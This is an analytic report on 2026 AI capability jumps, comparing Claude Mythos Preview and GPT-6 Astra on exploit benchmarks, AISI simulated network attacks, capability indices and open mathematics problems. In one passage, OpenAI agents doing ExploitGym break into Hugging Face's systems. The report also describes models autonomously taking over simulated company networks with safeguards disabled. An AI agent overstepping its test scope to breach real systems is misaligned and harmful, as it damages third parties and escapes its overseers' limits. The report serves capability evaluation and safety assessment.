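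Opus 4.6 was already good at finding software flaws, and it found the ones that Anthropic later used for the Firefox test. But Anthropic reports that the model turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

### The Firefox 147 test

Anthropic built the test from flaws in the Firefox 147 browser that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. The model received 50 categories of crash and had to use them to copy a secret file, which requires running forbidden code. It made five attempts from each category, or 250 in all. An attempt earned 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control of the program and 1 for full code execution.

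The model attacked only the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Anthropic left out the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised page, and several other defences. Even a full score therefore does not mean the model could have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

Anthropic published the scores as bar charts in its system card. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter, gives them as 84.0% for Mythos Preview and 15.2% for Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview figure matches the counts in Anthropic's launch article, which lists 181 full exploits and 29 cases of partial control, or 210 of 250 attempts. So 84% is the share of attempts that earned at least half marks, and 72.4% earned full marks.

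The gain in attempts with at least partial control is 3.4 log-odds, about the same as o1's gain over GPT-4o on the AIME mathematics exam. The gain in full exploits is larger. If Opus 4.6's two successes had come in 250 attempts, its rate would have been 0.8%, and the rise to Mythos Preview's 72.4% would be 5.8 log-odds.

But these percentages exaggerate the breadth of the improvement, because almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. The model could look through all the crashes and choose the most promising, whichever category it had started from. The 250 attempts were therefore closer to repetitions of one problem than to 250 different problems. A model that learns to exploit a single good flaw reliably can go from near 0% to near 100% on such a test, even if it cannot exploit any of the others.

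Anthropic ran a second version of the test without the crashes from those two flaws. Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. Its rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, which shows that it had relied mostly on those two flaws to get that far. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could use four distinct flaws to achieve full code execution, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably.

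Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better without the two flaws, rising from 4.4% to 12.0%. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognised the two as the best candidates and spent its effort on them without success. Without them, it explored the other flaws more thoroughly.

The size of the gap also depends on which grade is used. Anthropic later reran the test with Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than Mythos Preview but less capable. Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in 68.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 86.8%, a difference of 1.1 log-odds. But Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of attempts, against 70.8% for Mythos Preview, a difference of 3.2 log-odds. Most of the gap was in the final stage, going from partial control of the program to running code freely.

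### Older and newer benchmarks

Two established benchmarks showed much less improvement. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench. Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts, but Opus 4.6 had also scored 100%, so the benchmark could not measure any improvement.

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each with a real flaw in open-source software. The model gets a general description of the flaw and must trigger it, but does not need to gain control. Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%, a gain of 0.9 log-odds. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic later revised the score for Opus 4.6 to 74%, which reduces the gain to 0.5. CyberGym is also close to saturation. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview crashed the target program in 97.1% of tasks, so most of its failures came from triggering the wrong flaw. Epoch suspects that the instructions do not make clear that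 the model must trigger the intended one.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. Two harder ones appeared within weeks. One of them, ExploitGym, uses 898 flaws from the Linux kernel, Chrome's JavaScript engine and many other programs, and gives the model two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. The tasks involve hundreds of different flaws, so a trick that works on only one or two of them cannot produce this result.

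The other benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the same JavaScript engine but leaves standard defences on. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of them. No other model did so with the same software, although one succeeded twice with its developer's own tools. ExploitBench also measures 16 separate abilities on the way to a full exploit. Mythos Preview demonstrated 9.9 of these on average, compared with 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.5 for Opus 4.8.

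| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 15.2% | 84.0% | 3.4 |
| Firefox 147 without the two best flaws, at least partial control | 7.6% | 85.2% | 4.2 |
| ExploitGym | 1.7% | 17.5% | 2.5 |
| CyberGym | 67% (later 74%) | 83% | 0.9 (later 0.5) |
| Cybench | 100% | 100% | – |

Anthropic ran the Claude models itself in all these tests. ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts from their benchmark, and ExploitGym's scoring requires the model to retrieve a secret that it could not get without a working exploit. These checks make a false success unlikely, but they do not show that Anthropic put the same effort into eliciting both models' abilities.

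### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

AISI tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out an attack from beginning to end. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the test, The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that runs from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

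The rise from 16 to 22 steps, or from 50% to 69% of the range, is a moderate gain of 0.8 log-odds. The first complete attacks are less dramatic than they sound, because Opus 4.6 had already reached 28 steps in its best attempt, as *How good is Mythos?* points out. There were also only three, all by Mythos Preview. That would happen about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to finish.

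Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI gave it up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance on The Last Ones was still improving at that limit. Neither range had active defenders, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

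In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement over Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones is hard to attribute to luck, because if the two models had been equally likely to finish it, the newer checkpoint would have had all six successes only about once in 200 tries. The difference between the newer and earlier checkpoints on The Last Ones could be chance, though the newer one also did better on Cooling Tower.

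AISI also estimates time horizons from a set of shorter security tasks, requiring an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. Two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded its trend, but AISI could not establish by how much from these tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

### Two checkpoints under one name

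The dispute over whether Anthropic had exaggerated arose partly because people were referring to different versions of Mythos Preview. Some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, matched Mythos Preview on many cybersecurity tests and had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that several published results came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which performed close to GPT-5.5. On The Last Ones, for example, the early checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each finished 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's partners received the later, stronger version.

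The other source of confusion was that many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were saturated. ExploitBench and ExploitGym made the difference easier to see.

Whether Mythos Preview was a jump over Opus 4.6 does not depend on how it compares with GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had reached the same level in the same month, Anthropic would have had no lead, but the step up from Opus 4.6 would have been just as large. AISI also concluded from the two checkpoints that a notable jump can occur within a single model, without a new release.

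### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into a domain index and estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but both leads are measured against the same trend line, so some of the uncertainty is shared. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

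Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-bench, which tests whether models can exploit contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. AISI was the only independent tester for any of these four. The lead might have been larger if Epoch had included the later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, but it could not do so because AISI had not published an average number of steps.

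The index mostly measures exploitation. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it had to rely on reports from organisations that had used the model.

### Weaker evidence on finding flaws

At first sight, these reports suggest a jump in finding flaws too. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs after a search with Opus 4.6, then identified 271 flaws with Mythos.

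But the amount of searching also rose. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model through Project Glasswing, its programme for helping defenders repair important software. More computation and more attention from engineers may therefore explain some of the extra flaws found. Mozilla's two totals measure the difference between the models only if Mozilla put similar effort into both searches.

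The results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggest a smaller advantage. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, whose project had reportedly already used several AI scanners, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that those tools were already very good. It could also mean that curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, had few flaws left for any tool to find.

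AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is evidence against a sudden jump, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

Two tests partly control for the amount of searching. XBOW, a security company, compared the models on its own benchmark. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it also had the source code. These reductions equal at least 0.5 and 0.8 log-odds, a clear gain but far smaller than the gains in exploitation. Mythos Preview was also expensive, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results at lower cost.

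The other is Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test, in which a model must find a flaw without hints and then try to exploit it. It covers about 830 entry points into open-source programs. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found at least a crash in 76.7% of them, and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. In an earlier system card, Anthropic gave 61.5% as Opus 4.8's failure rate, which would make the gap in finding flaws much larger. Mythos Preview reached the highest exploit grade on 12 targets and Opus 4.8 on none.

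Exploiting flaws can also make finding them more useful. A working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real, so engineers waste less time on false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage for defenders may be that it can confirm flaws this way and better identify which ones are serious.

### How far the average moved

On GPQA Diamond, the science test, Opus 4.6 scored about 91% and Mythos Preview about 95%. Because both scores are near the maximum, this difference of about eight questions equals 0.6 log-odds, so it is larger than it looks beside the Firefox results. A broader measure is needed to tell whether average performance across domains changed little.

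Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, by applying Epoch's method to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

To check whether progress had accelerated, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its leading models over time and divided the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean no change in pace. Anthropic tried three dates for the break between the lines, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

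The ratio varies so much because a single jump affects the slope of a shorter line more. Suppose progress had been 14 points a year and a new model then gained 8 points in two months. A later line covering only those two months would rise at 48 points a year, giving a ratio of 3.4. If the line also covered the four ordinary months before, it would rise at about 25 points a year and the ratio would be 1.8. One unusual model can therefore produce a high slope ratio, even if the rate of progress has not changed permanently.

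In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, which was rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 after two months, when the trend would have added just over 2.

This estimate is uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and did little to determine its score. When Anthropic recalculated the AECI in June, it gave the model's best version 158.9 points, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Anthropic warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. When it removed groups of benchmarks and models to check the slope ratio, the ratio was relatively stable, but the size of the upward bend varied significantly.

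The gain might have been smaller on the public ECI. The writer Benjamin Todd says that Epoch AI had not published an official score for Mythos, but that outsiders believed it was on trend, which would mean a gain of a little over 2 points in two months.

Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity was 7 months. If its general lead was 5 months, as on Anthropic's index, measures of general capability hid only about 2 months of the cybersecurity lead. If the model was on trend overall, they hid all 7 months. Both figures are rough because the cybersecurity index compares Mythos Preview with the whole field, while Anthropic's index compares it with Anthropic's own models, and because the 90% interval on the cybersecurity lead is 10 months wide.

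Benchmark slopes allow a rough estimate of the step from Opus 4.6 itself. If ExploitGym's slope lies between those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, its gain of 2.5 log-odds equals 12 to 32 index points. Subtracting an average step of 8 points leaves a hidden step of 4 to 24 points. This assumes that a point on Anthropic's index equals one on Epoch's, which is plausible because both trends rise by about 14 points a year. Over the same range of slopes, CyberGym's gain equals only 3 to 11 points, so it may include no hidden step. The jump was therefore concentrated in exploiting flaws, though the model also improved in other areas, including on a mathematics olympiad.

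### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had accelerated its research, which would count towards a risk threshold in its safety policy. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

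Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast on average with Mythos Preview as with no AI help. But this applies to work on later models, not to the research that produced Mythos Preview. Anthropic also estimates that overall progress sped up less than twofold, since testing new ideas takes computing power as well as researchers' time.

Greater size may have contributed too. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, though this is only indirect evidence that it is larger. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which came after Mythos Preview, stayed on Anthropic's earlier trend line. They might have risen above it if the research advances had been easy to apply to any model.

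The advantage later extended to the less expensive Opus series. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index, making it the first Opus model on the higher Mythos trend line. It cost half as much as the Mythos-class model Mowshowitz compares it with.

### The restricted release and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for use in defensive cybersecurity. It chose to restrict access, although its safety policy did not require it to. According to The Decoder, about 50 companies had access, and some critics dismissed the restriction as excessive or as a publicity move. Anthropic monitored the partners for misuse but did not automatically block dangerous requests, since many are necessary for defensive work.

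Anthropic itself gained the new abilities more suddenly than the announcement date suggests. Its staff began using an early version on February 24, less than three weeks after the release of Opus 4.6. If that version was already as capable as the April one, the lead in cybersecurity would have been about 8 months instead of 7. However, the gap between AISI's two checkpoints shows that versions of Mythos Preview could differ considerably.

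The next gain was much smaller. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9, along with Claude Fable 5, a public version that passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview, the gain that the earlier trend would have predicted for two months. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the trend line once without making it steeper.

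Most of the security results also changed little. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, compared with 83.1%, and demonstrated 10.8 of the 16 abilities on ExploitBench, compared with 9.9. AISI found early checkpoints of Mythos 5 similar to Mythos Preview. The checkpoints finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower. Neither model completed a new range called Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine.

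Firefox was the exception. The rate of full exploits rose substantially, from 70.8% to 88.4%, or 1.1 log-odds. But success in this test had depended heavily on two flaws, so a model can gain many points by exploiting those two a little more reliably, without becoming much better at exploiting flaws in general.

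## From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in attacks on real and simulated systems

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. In an outside test of attacks on real products, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra also took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every run it completed, which Sol never did. Astra's average ability may have changed little, since one general index barely moved, but an unconfirmed score on the ECI would mean about seven months of progress in those eight weeks.

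### Irregular's comparison

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on three sets of challenges. The largest, FrontierCyber, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model receives a goal that testers can verify, and may have to find an unknown flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration to reach it. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the model must plan a whole attack and recover from failed steps. The third set has 22 short, well-defined tasks in three areas.

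| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% | 1.2 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| FrontierCyber, elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% | – |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Short tasks, network attack | 94% | 100% | – |
| Short tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | – |
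| Short tasks, evasion | 51% | 52% | 0.0 |

Both models were tested on the same version of FrontierCyber, so changes to the challenges cannot explain the gain. The 95% margin of error on the overall gain is about ±0.5 log-odds, estimated by the same rough method used for GPQA. The result is better supported than the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose large gain on OpenAI's tests did not appear on Irregular's tests.

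The difficulty levels are predictions, and they match the models' results poorly. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The elite level does seem harder. If Astra had a 39% chance of solving each elite challenge, as it did on the hard ones, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time.

Progress was also uneven within cybersecurity. Astra was much better than Sol at attacking real products but barely better at evading detection. But Irregular used only 22 short tasks across the three areas, so it could have missed a moderate gain in evasion. Sol had already scored 94% on the network tasks, which left little room for improvement.

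Some of Astra's advantage came from efficiency. Irregular estimates that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. A model that needs fewer tokens can get further within a fixed budget, so efficiency can also raise the success rate.

### OpenAI's own security tests

By then, OpenAI had stopped using the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench because both were saturated. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from newer tests, including ExploitBench. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting, up from Sol's 78.5%.

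OpenAI suspects that Astra had learned about some of the flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and exploited a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Sol scored 5.5% on it and Astra 39.0%, a gain of 2.4 log-odds.

The original test gives partial credit and combines five attempts, while OpenAI describes the new test's results as rates of full code execution. The difference between Astra's 100% on the original and 39% on the new test therefore does not measure how much it had memorised.

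Gains on the other tests varied widely:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench, 22 mostly unknown flaws | 4.5% | 45.5% | 2.9 |
| ExploitBench, 20 recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 2.4 |
| SRE-Bench, analysing programs without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.8 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 0.5 |
| SEC-Bench Pro, finding flaws in browser components | 79.1% | 85.4% | 0.4 |

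The two largest gains come from small tests that OpenAI built itself. The gain on the 20 recent flaws has a 95% margin of about 2 log-odds either way if each flaw counts as one observation. ExploitGym's result is much more precise because this version has 869 challenges, but its gain of 0.5 log-odds becomes 0.8 if the highest achievable score is 65%. Irregular's overall gain of 1.2 log-odds is between ExploitGym's and the two largest.

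### The AI Security Institute's hardest range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports results from Zero Energy, a much harder range than The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview first completed in April. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker. To succeed, a model had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

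Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and that GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor from November, succeeded in all 12. Sol failed every time. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Eleven successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time if the model's true success rate were below 76%, so GPT-6 Astra was reliable under these conditions.

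A rise from 0% to 100% may still exaggerate the improvement. Success rates don't count partial progress, so a model can make that jump by learning to overcome one last obstacle.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. The lack of active defenders matters particularly for Astra, because evasion was the skill in which Irregular had found almost no progress.

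AISI had meant the models to break into the outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services from the start, though without login credentials. If Sol had the same advantage, the error cannot explain why Astra succeeded and Sol did not. But because of the error, the test did not show whether Astra could have broken in from outside.

The result surprised AISI. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them. The set-up error may explain part of the surprise, since AISI presumably made its prediction for the harder starting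 position it had intended.

Success rate on Zero Energy no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped with the range, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, according to Help Net Security.

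### How far the average moved

Epoch AI scores Sol at 161.1 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. Sol gained 2.4 points over GPT-5.5 in 11 weeks, slightly less than the 3 points expected from the trend. Astra was released eight weeks after Sol, so the trend implies a gain of about 2 points.

Astra's score is reportedly 169, but Epoch's table from just before the release does not confirm this. If the figure is right, Astra gained about 8 points, equal to nearly seven months of progress. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. By that conversion, an 8-point gain would mean tasks about three times as long.

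By contrast, the two models score almost the same on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI lists Sol at 60.9 and Astra at 61.2 on the version in use at release. Astra's score fell sharply when Artificial Analysis revised its tests soon afterwards, so the near-tie may be due more to the choice of tests than to the models themselves.

OpenAI's release tables provide a rough check that does not depend on either index. They list both models' scores on 26 capability tests outside cybersecurity. If we treat every score as a success rate, the median gain on these tests is 0.4 log-odds. The median for the five security benchmarks in the same tables is 1.8, about four times as large. A gain of 0.4 log-odds equals 2 to 6 index points over the range of slopes from ARC-AGI to WeirdML. The typical field therefore seems to have improved at least as fast as the trend, but by less than the reported ECI score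 implies. OpenAI chose these tests and reports the best result at any reasoning setting, so other selections could give a different median.

The gains outside cybersecurity were very uneven:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| AutomationBench, professional tasks | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.8 |
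| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% | 0.3 |
| BrowseComp, web research | 90.4% | 91.5% | 0.1 |
| DeepSWE, coding | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 |
| LifeSciBench, life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.0 |

Besides hacking, Astra made large gains in research-level mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. OpenAI lists Sol at 17.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If that score came from the standard test, it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on the same test. That is a gain of 2.0 log-odds, larger than the gain on FrontierCyber.

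GPQA Diamond and BrowseComp had little room for improvement. The lack of progress on LifeSciBench is more informative, because 60% is probably not close to the maximum score. Results on other biology tests are consistent with it. OpenAI reports that SecureBio measured a record 57.8% for Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, but found it roughly level with Sol on a test about human pathogens and 6 points worse on World Class Biology. On a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529.

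OpenAI also warns that some of Astra's reported biology scores rose sharply mainly because the model refused more often. OpenAI's adjusted scores count refusals as successes, so safety training alone can make a model appear to improve sharply in one domain.

AISI estimated that Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, at a 50% success rate, on competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Most general benchmarks would not show this gain because they let models reason at length. The gain matters for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading their reasoning.

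For attacks on real products, the hidden step may be modest. The FrontierCyber gain is equivalent to 6 to 16 index points across the usual range of slopes. If Astra's ECI score was 169, the hidden step was at most about 8 points and may have been zero. If Astra only kept up with the trend, the step was about 4 to 13 points. CyScenarioBench gives almost the same ranges.

### The first Critical rating

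On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. It came to this conclusion the night before, after several days of results from its own tests. Sol and earlier models had reached only the High level.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits of every severity level in many hardened, critical real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

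The notice came four weeks after Sol's release, so the gap between the two models was shorter inside OpenAI than the release dates suggest, unless Sol had also existed for some time before its release. OpenAI responded by isolating its test environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, protecting its weights more strongly and monitoring all its work as an agent. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

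A separate incident also delayed development. While taking the ExploitGym test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its security. The company held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted a large one on August 28.

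On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, which it had never given a model before. Two days later, it released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced security work, such as writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model for such work. The test scores were obtained without these safeguards, so they overstate what an ordinary user could do with Astra.

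OpenAI based the rating partly on attacks against a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Its experts supervised the tests but gave Astra no ideas or directions. OpenAI reports that Astra took 29 hours to compromise a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to compromise the official release. Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

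These results are strong evidence that Astra could attack some hardened products, but they cover only two targets, and the definition requires "many". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its results may differ because OpenAI gave Astra the source code and let it use up to 64 subagents. The Zero Energy result later strengthened the case under the second condition, because both Astra models received only a goal and found their own way through a hardened network, though the network had no active defenders.

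The new rating is weak evidence of how much Astra improved on Sol, because OpenAI's models had already improved considerably since the first High rating in February while staying at that level. OpenAI also did not publish results for Sol on the same browser and operating system, so those attacks do not show how much of the ability was new.

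## OpenAI's 2026 models and open problems in mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. In a November 22 post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year, and that solutions began to appear one after another when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The post graphs log-perplexity for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, so readers can compare this general measure with the change in mathematics. But it gives no success rates for the earlier models, which makes it hard to check how sudden the change was.

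### Log-perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. The last column of this table assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
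|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Models with major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | below 0.8 | above 45% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in quick succession | about 0.76 | 47% |

The full graph does not show the gradual improvement that these four rows suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but did little better, and that progress resumed with GPT-5.3. Microsoft tested one of its own models on OpenAI's data and reported a score of 0.819, which it described as close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. If Sol scored about 0.82, the score fell by about 0.06 from Sol to the 0.76 model, three quarters as much as it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

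The general measure was moving unusually fast when the mathematical results arrived. OpenAI calls the 2026 acceleration steep and attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. This measure alone gave reason to expect new abilities, but not specifically in mathematics.

### The October manuscripts

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that a result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes part of the prompt, including an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

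OpenAI had used far more computation in September to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on that and other problems, and found the proof after 88 hours. The October set-up was simple by comparison, so elaborate software around the model probably doesn't explain the October results.

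Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which refute a claim with a single unusual object. OpenAI's release also covers 90 (18%) of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models, so the successes were not confined to obscure questions.

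Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On October 10, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. In November, the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean, put the share at about 45%. People still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Even if a fifth of the results without Lean proofs turned out to be wrong, about 329 would remain, and the success rate would fall only from 9.3% to 8.2%.

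One of the computer-checked results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the edge of the strip, and this region narrows further up. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also excludes real parts below 1/8. As a result, the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). In November, a proof of the full hypothesis, also made with AI, reduced this bound to about x^(1/2).

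The zeta result was an exception to the standard procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours of computation. The result is therefore poor evidence of what the model can do with a single prompt.

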